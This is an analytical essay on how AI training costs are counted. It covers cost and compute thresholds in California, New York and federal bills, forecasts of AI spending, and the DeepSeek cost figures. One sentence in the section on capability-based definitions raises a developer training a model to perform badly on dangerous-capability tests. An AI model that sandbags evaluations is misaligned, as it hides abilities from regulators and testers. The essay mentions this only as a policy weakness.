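Line A of the ledger, the final run, costs $94 million if the developer owns its chips and $144 million if it rents them. SB 1047 would not have covered the run at either price, because it used only 9×10^25 operations, but a law whose only test was a cost of $100 million would cover it if the developer rented its chips and not if it owned them. Requiring every developer to calculate the cost at cloud prices removes this difference. It also stops developers from lowering the figure by assuming that their chips will last longer.

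The rule still doesn't fully specify which cloud price to use. New York's version specified "average published market prices" in the United States. Published prices are easy to check, but they tend to be higher than what large customers pay. At October 2026 H100 prices, line A costs $254 million at the advertised $3.53 an hour but $197 million at the $2.74 paid in actual transactions. *RTFB*, a commentary on the New York bill, calls the bill's definition as clear and generous as one could hope. The definition is generous in letting developers assess their own costs, but it is less clear about which chip to price or for what length of contract.

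The number format also affects the dollar cost, although it doesn't change the number of operations. If a developer trained in 8-bit arithmetic at the 44% utilisation in NVIDIA's benchmark, 10^26 operations would take 32 million chip-hours. That would cost $87 million at the transaction price and $113 million at the advertised one. Real clusters are much larger than the one in the benchmark and would probably run less efficiently, but at $2 a chip-hour any utilisation above 28% would keep the run under $100 million. A developer could therefore have passed 10^26 operations and stayed outside the law just by training in 8-bit arithmetic, which is a common technique.

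According to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, SB 1047 would also have set its fines as a percentage of the cost of computing. A lower price would therefore have reduced the fine even for a developer that the bill clearly covered.

### New York's two versions

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), usually called the RAISE Act, defined compute cost as the cost of the final training run alone, excluding experiments, failed runs and synthetic data. Like SB 1047, it covered a model only if its training met both thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million.

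It went further than the EU on distillation. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its own final run cost more than $5 million. The 30-billion-parameter student that the ledger's developer could distil from its large model needs about 2.9 million chip-hours. That costs $5.8 million at $2 per chip-hour, which is over the threshold, and $4.9 million at $1.70, which is under it. But the clause applied only if the teacher had met both of the main tests. The ledger's large model used fewer than 10^26 operations, so the clause would not have covered its student at either price.

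The clause also covered only supervised learning that produces a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities". A developer could have argued that it excluded a noticeably weaker model, or one trained through reinforcement learning with the larger model scoring its outputs.

The act's duties applied to large developers, meaning those that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A company training from scratch passed that total with its first frontier model, so the threshold made a difference only for companies that distilled other people's models. If each distilled model cost $6 million, such a company would have passed $100 million with its seventeenth.

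According to the New York State Legislature's text, the 2026 amendment dropped the cost test and the distillation clause. The law now defines a frontier model solely by a threshold of 10^26 operations, counted as in SB 53. The heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that SB 53 uses the same figure. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

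Cheaper chips therefore now bring more small developers under the law, where before they took models out of it. Small developers have lighter duties. They have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model they release, but the section on civil penalties mentions only large developers.

### What revenue misses

Revenue has practical advantages. Auditors check it, companies know it soon after the year ends, and nobody has to divide it among models. It is also a fair guide to whether a company can afford to comply. Revenue is hard to game because few companies would turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety framework.

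But revenue measures past sales, and a developer can spend heavily before it sells much. The company in Dario Amodei's example spends $10 billion on training in 2025, but under the New York and California rule its status that year depends on its 2024 revenue, which was $200 million. It would not take on the heaviest duties until 2026.

A well-funded lab that sells nothing would never take on these duties. It has no customers to misuse its models, but thieves could steal the weights, and the models could cause harm while the lab's own staff were using them. New York's law requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use. The revenue test exempts this lab from that duty, even though the duty matters most when a lab keeps its best model private.

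Politics strongly influenced the threshold. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists an increase from $100 million to $500 million among the changes that SB 53's sponsors made to satisfy opponents.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the threshold on a company's annual spending on AI research and development, or on computing. They estimate that only five to ten US companies build frontier systems. A company-level threshold would cover all of a company's models, including small ones like OpenAI's o1-mini, which SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered even though it beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. It would also suit rules that aren't about any one model, such as those for protecting research secrets from insiders. Regulators would not have to divide the cost of shared research between models, but they would still have to decide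 what counts as AI research at a company that also makes cars or runs a search engine.

Congress has also considered dollar thresholds. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill of June 2026, set a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, according to a news report on ArcaMax. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft applied a revenue test even to the ordinary "frontier developer" category, which has none in the state laws. The following month, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combined a much lower revenue threshold with a spending test.

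| Law or bill | Which models | Which developers have the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version (2024, vetoed) | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Anyone who trains such a model |
| RAISE Act, first version (2025) | The same, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over $100 million spent in total on training frontier models |
| SB 53 (2025) and amended RAISE Act (2026) | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year |
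| FRONTIER Act (2026, bill) | Over 10^26 operations | Over $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending in 36 months |

The FRONTIER Act also has a top tier, which would require developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of spending to hire independent verifiers. Amodei's example company would enter the lower tier at the start of 2025, a year earlier than under the state laws. A lab with no sales would still not be covered, because a developer has to meet both the revenue and spending thresholds.

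The bill counts spending whether the company expenses or capitalises it, but the total might depend on whether the company rents or buys its chips. The ledger's developer spends $914 million if it rents them, which is below $1 billion. If it instead paid $1.5 billion for the 30,000 chips used in its final run, the bill's phrase "amounts paid or incurred" could cover the whole price at once, or only the share that belongs to development rather than to serving customers. The bill doesn't say how to work out that share.

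### Seven principles for the count

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for any law that counts cost or compute. The broadest is to count all the technical work behind a model, including teacher models, discarded branches and even multiplications by zero, because developers could hide work in any exempt activity. Under this principle, the total for the ledger's model includes the failed run and is at least 1.35×10^26 operations and $276 million. They treat basic research as a grey area, and including all the experiments would roughly double both figures.

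A wide count makes it harder for a developer to hide work, but more of the total depends on how the developer divides shared research among its models. A wide count is also easier to check against cloud companies' records, and *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that any one provider will have few customers with access to enough computing to train a frontier model. A regulator could use those records to detect a total that was far too low, but not to tell whether the developer had charged an experiment to the right model.

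The definition of development leaves out human labour, which creates a loophole. Training examples bought from a contractor seem to count as a purchase, while the same examples written by the developer's employees do not. A developer close to a cost threshold could therefore stay under it by hiring the writers as employees.

Casper and colleagues would exempt open resources that a developer gets free from others. It is often impossible to find out what an open model cost, and everyone else can use it too. To stop a developer from publishing a half-finished model and then finishing it free of charge, they suggest still counting anything the developer itself released in the previous six months or so. A developer could get around that by waiting seven months, but the delay would set it back in such a fast-moving field, and competitors would have the model in the meantime. The more serious objection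 is that a company could take a very capable open model, remove its safeguards with a little fine-tuning, and have almost no costs that count. SB 53 avoids this by including the operations used to train the base model. Casper and colleagues accept that regulators may want a special rule for such cases.

They would also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as filtering child abuse images out of the data or testing whether the model helps with weapons. Otherwise, a developer just under a threshold would have a reason to skip this work. But a lot of safety work also makes models more useful, and developers have an incentive to label ordinary training as safety. Testing and filtering are fairly easy to identify, but fine-tuning is much harder, and a regulator could reasonably refuse to exempt it. The FRONTIER Act instead counts spending on security and evaluation. That is simpler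 to administer, and with a threshold of $1 billion, it would discourage very few companies from doing this work.

**Reasonable estimates** are unavoidable. For example, a developer that buys answers from another company's model knows what it paid but not how many operations the model used to produce them. Yet a developer near a threshold will choose the lowest reasonable estimate, and the choice of rental price alone can double the cost of line A. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators publish methods and margins of error. For thresholds set in dollars, regulators could also publish the rental price.

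**Itemised reports**, which would list each activity and justify each exemption, are probably the most useful of the seven proposals. Developers already keep records of chip-hours, so the reports shouldn't cost much to produce, and regulators could keep them confidential. But they would not help if only companies above the threshold had to file them, because a developer that stayed below it by claiming doubtful exemptions would never have to justify them. The threshold for reporting would need to be well below the threshold for the other duties.

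Casper and colleagues want independent thresholds for cost and compute, so that passing either one is enough. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act require a model to pass both. Line A is over $100 million in rent but under 10^26 operations, so only independent thresholds would cover it. Having two separate tests makes it harder for developers to escape the law by shifting work between cheap computing and expensive human data, and each test provides a check if the other figure is wrong or fraudulent. However, the law can also expand for reasons unrelated to risk. A run of 5×10^25 operations costs $80 million at $2 a chip-hour and $110 million at $2.74, so a chip shortage could bring the same model under the law.

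That makes **regular updates** more important, but the quarterly or half-yearly schedule that Casper and colleagues mention looks unrealistic in the United States. According to *Legal Considerations*, an agency usually has to publish a proposed change and answer public comments, which takes from several months to several years. The paper gives the example of export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s and early 2000s, which set a limit based on a computer's theoretical speed. Ordinary computers kept reaching the limit, so the government had to raise it repeatedly, and theoretical speed eventually became useless as a measure.

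Frequent changes to the threshold would also be hard on developers, who book chips more than a year ahead and could be partway through a training run when it changes. It would be more workable to review the threshold once a year and apply any change only to runs that start after the review.

Legislators have mostly chosen instead to limit officials' power to change definitions and thresholds. SB 53's sponsors removed a power to adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes another federal bill, which would let the energy secretary propose a new definition but would require Congress to approve it. The FRONTIER Act provides for a review every two years, but officials could only raise the thresholds. If better methods let a company build a dangerous model for $500 million, only Congress could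 extend the heavier duties to that company.

### Definitions by capability

Other recent federal measures don't use training cost or operations to decide which models they cover. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July, would cover any model that performs at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that someone could modify to do so. A new board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop tests for these capabilities. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model was available.

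The wording closely follows a definition in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which applied to models that someone could "easily" modify in this way. Warner's bill leaves out that word, so it could cover models that would take a lot of work to make dangerous.

A definition like this doesn't go out of date when chips become cheaper or algorithms improve. It would cover a small distilled model that is as dangerous as its teacher, and it wouldn't cover a harmless model just because it was expensive to train.

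The obvious weakness is measurement. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), which critiques a different proposal, objects that experts have no agreed way to test for loss of control, self-improvement or even help with weapons. It also objects to leaving the tests for the government to develop later with the companies being measured. Warner's board would also include experts from AI developers, although its members could not vote on matters that directly and materially benefit their employers.

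Another problem is that nobody can test a model until it exists. This matters less for Warner's bill, which applies just before release, than for a law about training or internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that much of the value of regulation at this stage comes from helping the government learn about dangerous abilities before they appear, which a law that applies only after someone has found them can't do.

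A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests. The modification clause offers some protection, because a hidden ability that fine-tuning could restore would still count, but testers would have to look for it.

Two other measures leave the threshold to officials. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order from June 2026, calls for a classified process to test models' hacking abilities and determine which count as "covered frontier models". Companies' participation is voluntary. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give the commerce secretary 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds", which could include a number of operations or dollars.

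The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) recommends using compute as an initial filter and capability tests as a complement, which would leave officials with far fewer models to test. But if officials tested only the models that the filter selected, a small distilled model could again escape oversight, which is one of the main problems that capability tests are supposed to solve.

None of the federal bills is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as still in committee, and King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes Warner's bill as unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ends. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in 2027.

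## Forecasts built on training cost

Forecasts of AI progress often start with spending, because it has followed a fairly steady trend. A forecaster extrapolates the cost of training, uses chip prices to convert the dollars into operations, uses scaling laws to convert the operations into capability, and then asks how long anyone can keep paying. These calculations need different cost figures, and a forecaster who uses one figure for all of them will get some wrong.

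### From dollars to capability

To extrapolate training costs, forecasters need a series that covers the same activities, priced the same way, every year. The amortised cost of the final run, which has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year, is a reasonable choice, because an error of the same percentage every year doesn't affect the growth rate.

To convert dollars into operations, the forecaster needs a hardware price on the same basis as the cost, whether purchase or rental. If performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, a developer that spends 2.4 times as much on its own chips gets 3.6 times as many operations. If the developer instead keeps renting H100s and rents rise by 40%, the same increase in spending gets it only 1.7 times as many.

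Scaling laws relate the number of operations in pretraining to loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A forecaster using these laws therefore needs a count of operations that excludes post-training and experiments. If loss is proportional to the number of operations to the power −0.07, using ten times as many operations reduces loss by 15%.

The forecaster also has to allow for better methods, which reduce the compute needed for a given result. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how quickly this happens, in which the compute needed halves every six, seven and a half, or eight months. These small differences compound, so over three years the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 64, 28 or 23, respectively.

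Developers pay for these improvements mostly through research and data, which the cost of the final run doesn't include. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of public training methods and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025 and compared their test scores. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better methods by a factor of 3.7. If the two effects multiply, the compute needed fell by a factor of 44 in six years, or 1.9 a year, which is much slower than the other estimates.

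Scale could explain some of the difference, since Patel and Han's largest models used only 10^19 operations. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) points out that many new methods help large models more than small ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts design saves 10% at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Some of the measured progress in methods may therefore depend on runs getting larger, so efficiency may not keep improving at the same rate if runs stop growing.

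Forecasting when the money will run out requires another figure, based on purchase prices and signed contracts. The final run in the ledger uses up $94 million of hardware and electricity, but someone must first put up $1.5 billion for the cluster.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-5 is a good test of forecasts based on the final training run. Each full generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have used about 10^27 operations if it had followed that pattern. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

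Epoch AI's explanation is that reasoning techniques had made post-training a much better use of money. OpenAI could in principle have applied them to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and training data it probably didn't have. Anthropic's models were also beating OpenAI's at coding, so OpenAI had good reason not to wait.

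Chips were also scarce. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A training run of 10^27 operations would have occupied around half of them for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible" because OpenAI needed them for customers and experiments.

While the final run shrank, OpenAI's R&D compute spending grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. About half of its compute that year went to R&D, which gives about $8 billion, roughly in line with the projection. A forecaster who tracked only final runs would have seen a slowdown and missed the 60% to 80% growth in research spending.

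The two series also can't be substituted for each other. Final runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, so an analyst might have multiplied the cost of the 2025 final runs by ten to estimate that year's total. If those runs had become much cheaper, the analyst would have reported a sharp fall in research spending during a year of rapid growth.

Even a series limited to final runs depends on which models the forecaster includes. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The largest runs were growing about fivefold a year, which would have produced a 56-fold increase over the same period. The largest models weren't always the best. Grok 4's training run was unusually large, but Transformer reports that evaluators didn't find the model markedly better than GPT-5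 or Claude Opus 4.

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released several GPT-6 models and published data on their pretraining, but not the number of operations, so the prediction is still hard to check.

### Company spending on compute

Total compute spending is easier to find than research spending. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

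These totals include the cost of serving customers, which can grow at a very different rate from research spending. According to the figures Epoch AI uses, OpenAI's compute spending grew 2.4 times, from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16 billion in 2025. R&D compute spending grew only 1.6 times, from $5 billion to $8 billion, while inference spending grew more than fourfold. A forecaster who applied the total's growth rate to R&D would have overestimated R&D compute spending in 2025 by about half.

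Forecasters lack information on how each company divides its chips between research and customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measurements the public can follow, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. If several developers published the same breakdown every quarter, forecasters could track research compute over time without relying on leaked investor documents.

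### Does research spending explain progress better?

In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure of pretraining progress that doesn't depend on cost. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next word. The loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, and the model's loss is the average over all the tokens in the test.

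overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. These correspond to average probabilities (geometric means) of 37% and 40% for the correct token. A later model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these data, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one.

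The size of the final run seems to have been a poor guide to progress in the years before 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though the models became much more capable. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also found that three of four capability measures began to rise faster around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth used a coding test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on.

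In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among open reasoning models with the same loss, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as they did at the open frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. If it does, a forecast based only on pretraining would miss about half of the improvement.

The acceleration in 2026 is harder to attribute. Suppose loss falls with compute to the power 0.07. Reducing loss from 0.91 to 0.76 then takes 13 times the compute, or an equivalent gain from better methods or a mix of the two. If methods improved threefold a year, they could account for the whole reduction in less than two and a half years with no increase in run size. Even the figure of 13 is uncertain, because no model can predict text perfectly. If a loss of 0.4 were impossible to remove, the same improvement would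 take about 145 times the compute. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training operations on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the effect of run size from other factors.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks public information explains most of the jump. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research using chips it had acquired in the meantime. If so, research spending affected loss after a delay of up to two years, and the rapid fall was a one-time catch-up, so extrapolating it through 2027 would be a mistake. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but it is a simpler explanation than a permanent change in the pace of research.

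The measurements may also be misleading. Don't Worry About the Vase suggests that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens each contained 10% more text, a model that predicted the text equally well would have a loss of about 1.00 instead of 0.91. An uncorrected change could hide progress after GPT-4, but it would not explain the acceleration in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed the tokenizer again. The test sample was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact.

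OpenAI's loss has improved faster than its earlier trend, but two capability indexes have not departed from theirs, according to a METR research note from 5 December described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more tokens.

Anthropic has since published its own loss curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), considers loss useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

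Research spending fits OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025 better than the size of its final training runs does. This is weak evidence, because almost everything at the company grew in those years, including revenue, and anything that grew would appear to explain the progress. For 2026, outsiders don't know how many operations each run used or how much research spending was behind it, so they can't tell which mattered more.

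### The ledger after three years

The table extrapolates the invented ledger for three years. The final run's cost grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, and R&D compute grows by a factor of either three or four, the annual growth rates of total compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Year | Final run | R&D compute at 3 times a year | Final run's share | R&D compute at 4 times a year | Final run's share |
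|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $144 million | $614 million | 23% | $614 million | 23% |
| 1 | $346 million | $1.8 billion | 19% | $2.5 billion | 14% |
| 2 | $829 million | $5.5 billion | 15% | $9.8 billion | 8% |
| 3 | $2.0 billion | $17 billion | 12% | $39 billion | 5% |

The two forecasts of R&D compute differ by more than $22 billion after three years, although their growth rates look similar. In both, the final run becomes a much smaller part of the total. An analyst who kept multiplying the cost of the final run by the original ratio of about four would estimate R&D compute at $8.5 billion in the third year, half of the lower forecast.

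The final run's share of R&D compute falls only if R&D compute grows faster than the final run, which isn't certain. The rates of three and four include inference, and OpenAI's R&D compute grew only about 1.6 times in 2025. At that rate, the ledger's R&D compute would reach $2.5 billion in the third year, and the final run would take up 79% of it. In the fourth year the final run would cost more than the R&D total that includes it, which is impossible, so one of the two trends would have to change before then.

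The result would also change if the cost of the final run grew faster. Epoch AI's more recent work estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, which would bring the ledger's final run to $6.2 billion. The run's share would then rise to 37% if R&D compute tripled each year, or fall to 16% if it quadrupled.

Converting the forecast from dollars into operations adds another uncertainty. If performance per dollar improved by 49% a year, the $2.0 billion run would perform about 4.1×10^27 operations. If chips cost as much per operation as they do now, it would perform 1.2×10^27. Both estimates are far above California's threshold, but the first is more than three times the second.

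### How a cost series goes wrong

**Widening the cost boundary partway through a series** can make costs appear to grow faster than they do. Suppose an analyst counts only the ledger's final run at first, then adds synthetic data three years later, when developers have begun reporting it. If both costs grow 2.4 times a year, the series rises from $144 million to $3.2 billion, an apparent growth rate of 2.8 times a year. Extrapolating that rate for three more years gives $69 billion instead of the correct $44 billion for the wider boundary. The analyst can avoid this error by recalculating the earlier years with the wider boundary or by keeping two separate series.

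The work included in the final training run can also change while the analyst's method stays the same. Epoch AI gives the example of a large model that generates training data for a smaller one. A developer that adopts this approach moves work out of the final run, so its final-run costs grow more slowly even if its total costs don't.

When prices rise, spending on compute can grow faster than the amount of computing. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) puts the expensive short-term capacity in Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill at $5 billion. If that capacity cost twice as much per unit as capacity under long contracts, and Anthropic had bought none in the second quarter, then its spending rose by 77% between the quarters while the amount of computing rose by only about 32%.

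The distortion matters less over a longer period. From 2023 to the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's spending grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year. Pricing the short-term capacity at half its cost lowers that to 3.9. Growth rates from one or two quarters are therefore less reliable for forecasting, especially during a chip shortage.

Counting chips instead of dollars doesn't solve the problem, because newer chips are more powerful. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% from the second to the third quarter of 2026, while the computing power of those shipments doubled. H100-equivalents measure quantity better because they weight each chip by its peak speed.

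**Double counting** happens when an analyst adds the purchase price of chips to their depreciation. If the ledger's developer bought its $1.5 billion cluster and spread the cost evenly over six years, depreciation would be $250 million a year. Counting both would give $1.75 billion in the first year and $3 billion over the six years, twice what the developer paid.

Double counting is easier to miss when two companies are involved. Amazon buys chips and rents some of them to Anthropic. Amazon's capital spending and Anthropic's compute bill both cover those chips, so adding the two overstates the cost of the industry's computing. An industry total should include either what the owners spend or what the users pay.

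### When chips or money run out

Developers can't keep increasing their computing power faster than the world's supply grows, but so far they have had room to do so. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025, measured by computing power. The five best-equipped developers probably used less than half.

OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's AI computing power tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's total and both trends continued, they would use about 80% of it within five years. More recent data suggest their share could grow faster. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the world's total stock grew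 at that rate and the two companies continued to quadruple theirs each year, they would need all of it in about three and a half years, around the middle of 2029.

They would have to slow down before then, unless chip production accelerated. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, spending would have to grow about 2.7 times a year to quadruple the supply of computing every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks spending could grow that much only if AI greatly accelerated the whole economy.

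Slower growth in computing capacity would make it much harder to continue the old pattern of GPT generations, in which training compute increased a hundredfold every two years. If each training run uses the same share of capacity, that pace requires capacity to grow tenfold a year. If capacity grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, a hundredfold increase takes about five years.

Money could become a constraint before chips do. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to fund further growth from savings, borrowing or new investors. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

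Revenue growth supports that conclusion up to the summer. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, calculate that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Their revenue grew at least as fast as their compute spending.

Anthropic's growth has since slowed. Its annualised revenue reportedly rose from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026), which is equivalent to growing 2.4 times a year. If revenue kept growing at that pace while compute spending quadrupled, compute would rise from 58% of revenue to about 96% in a year, leaving almost nothing for staff and other expenses. Three months is a short period to extrapolate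 from, and Anthropic could raise more capital, but it couldn't let compute spending grow that much faster than revenue for long.

Signed contracts are a better guide to near-term spending than the trend, although they are only a minimum. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That averages about $108 billion a year, well above its current annualised compute spending of nearly $40 billion. But if spending continued to quadruple each year, Anthropic would spend $451.6 billion in about two years. The trend can therefore continue only if Anthropic signs many more contracts.

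A limit on total computing wouldn't immediately stop final runs from growing. Suppose final runs use a tenth of a developer's R&D compute and their operations grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, while its R&D compute grows by a factor of only 2.5. Final runs would take more than four years to reach half of R&D compute. During that time, a forecaster following final runs might not notice the limit, even though the developer would be giving up a growing share of its experiments to keep the trend going.

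## Cost figures in claims about an AI race

Commentators also use training costs as evidence of who is ahead in AI and how hard each side is trying. The best-known example is the $5.576 million figure for DeepSeek-V3. In January 2025, about a month after V3, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 on important tests. Obsolete's *DeepSeek Made it Even Harder for US AI Companies to Ever Reach Profitability* describes how the story quickly spread that a small Chinese company had matched billion-dollar American models for a few million dollars. Nvidia lost about $600 billion of market value in one day.

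### What the $5.576 million covers

The figure is the 2.788 million chip-hours used in V3's final run multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Nearly all of those hours went to pretraining, which lasted about 54 days on the 2,048 Nvidia H800s described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*.

The number of chip-hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for a model like V3. Its predicted cost was only $2.9 million, mostly because it assumed a rent of about $1.16 per chip-hour. Outsiders can check the model's size, which is public, but not the number of tokens it was trained on.

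The figure leaves out earlier research, as DeepSeek acknowledged. Some of that work went into the previous model, DeepSeek-V2, where the company had already tested V3's two main design features. The figure also leaves out staff and the training of R1, and it is calculated as if the cluster were rented. Buying 2,048 chips at the ledger's $50,000 each would have cost about $102 million.

DeepSeek later published a cost of $294,000 for R1, or 147,000 chip-hours at $2 each. That covers only turning V3's base model into a reasoning model, so anyone starting from nothing would have to add the cost of V3. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists $530,000 for the reinforcement learning stage of MiniMax-M1, which also started from an existing model, so R1's cost is not unusual for this stage.

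Estimates of DeepSeek's total resources are far larger and less certain. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei cited a SemiAnalysis report that the company had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. He estimated that they cost around $1 billion, but cautioned that the report might not be true. That is $20,000 a chip, so the estimate probably leaves out servers and networking. If the number of chips is right, V3's final run used less than 1% of the chip-hours available to DeepSeek in a year. Outsiders don't know how DeepSeek divided the rest among experiments, other models and serving users.

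### Comparing like with like

The claim that DeepSeek did for $6 million what cost American companies billions compares the cost of renting chips for one training run with the budgets of whole companies. Dividing $1 billion of chips by DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million gives a ratio of about 180, but dividing the cost of DeepSeek's own chips by that figure would give the same ratio. Amodei guessed that the major US developers had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek. He also disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model of June 2024, had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, it is about four to nine times V3's figure.

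Another popular claim was that R1 was 27 times cheaper than o1. That ratio matches the prices the two companies charged customers per output token. Those prices depend on inference costs and profit margins as well as training costs.

A fairer comparison takes the chip-hours used in each final training run and prices them all at the same rental rate. The table combines figures from *Buy versus Build an LLM* with Meta's figure for Llama.

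| Model | Training tokens | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 a chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, 2025) | Not published | 2.1 million (H100) | $4.2 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 14.8 trillion | 2.8 million (H800) | $5.6 million |
| Apertus-70B (Swiss universities, 2025) | About 15 trillion | About 6 million (H200) | $12 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 15.6 trillion | 30.8 million (H100) | $62 million |

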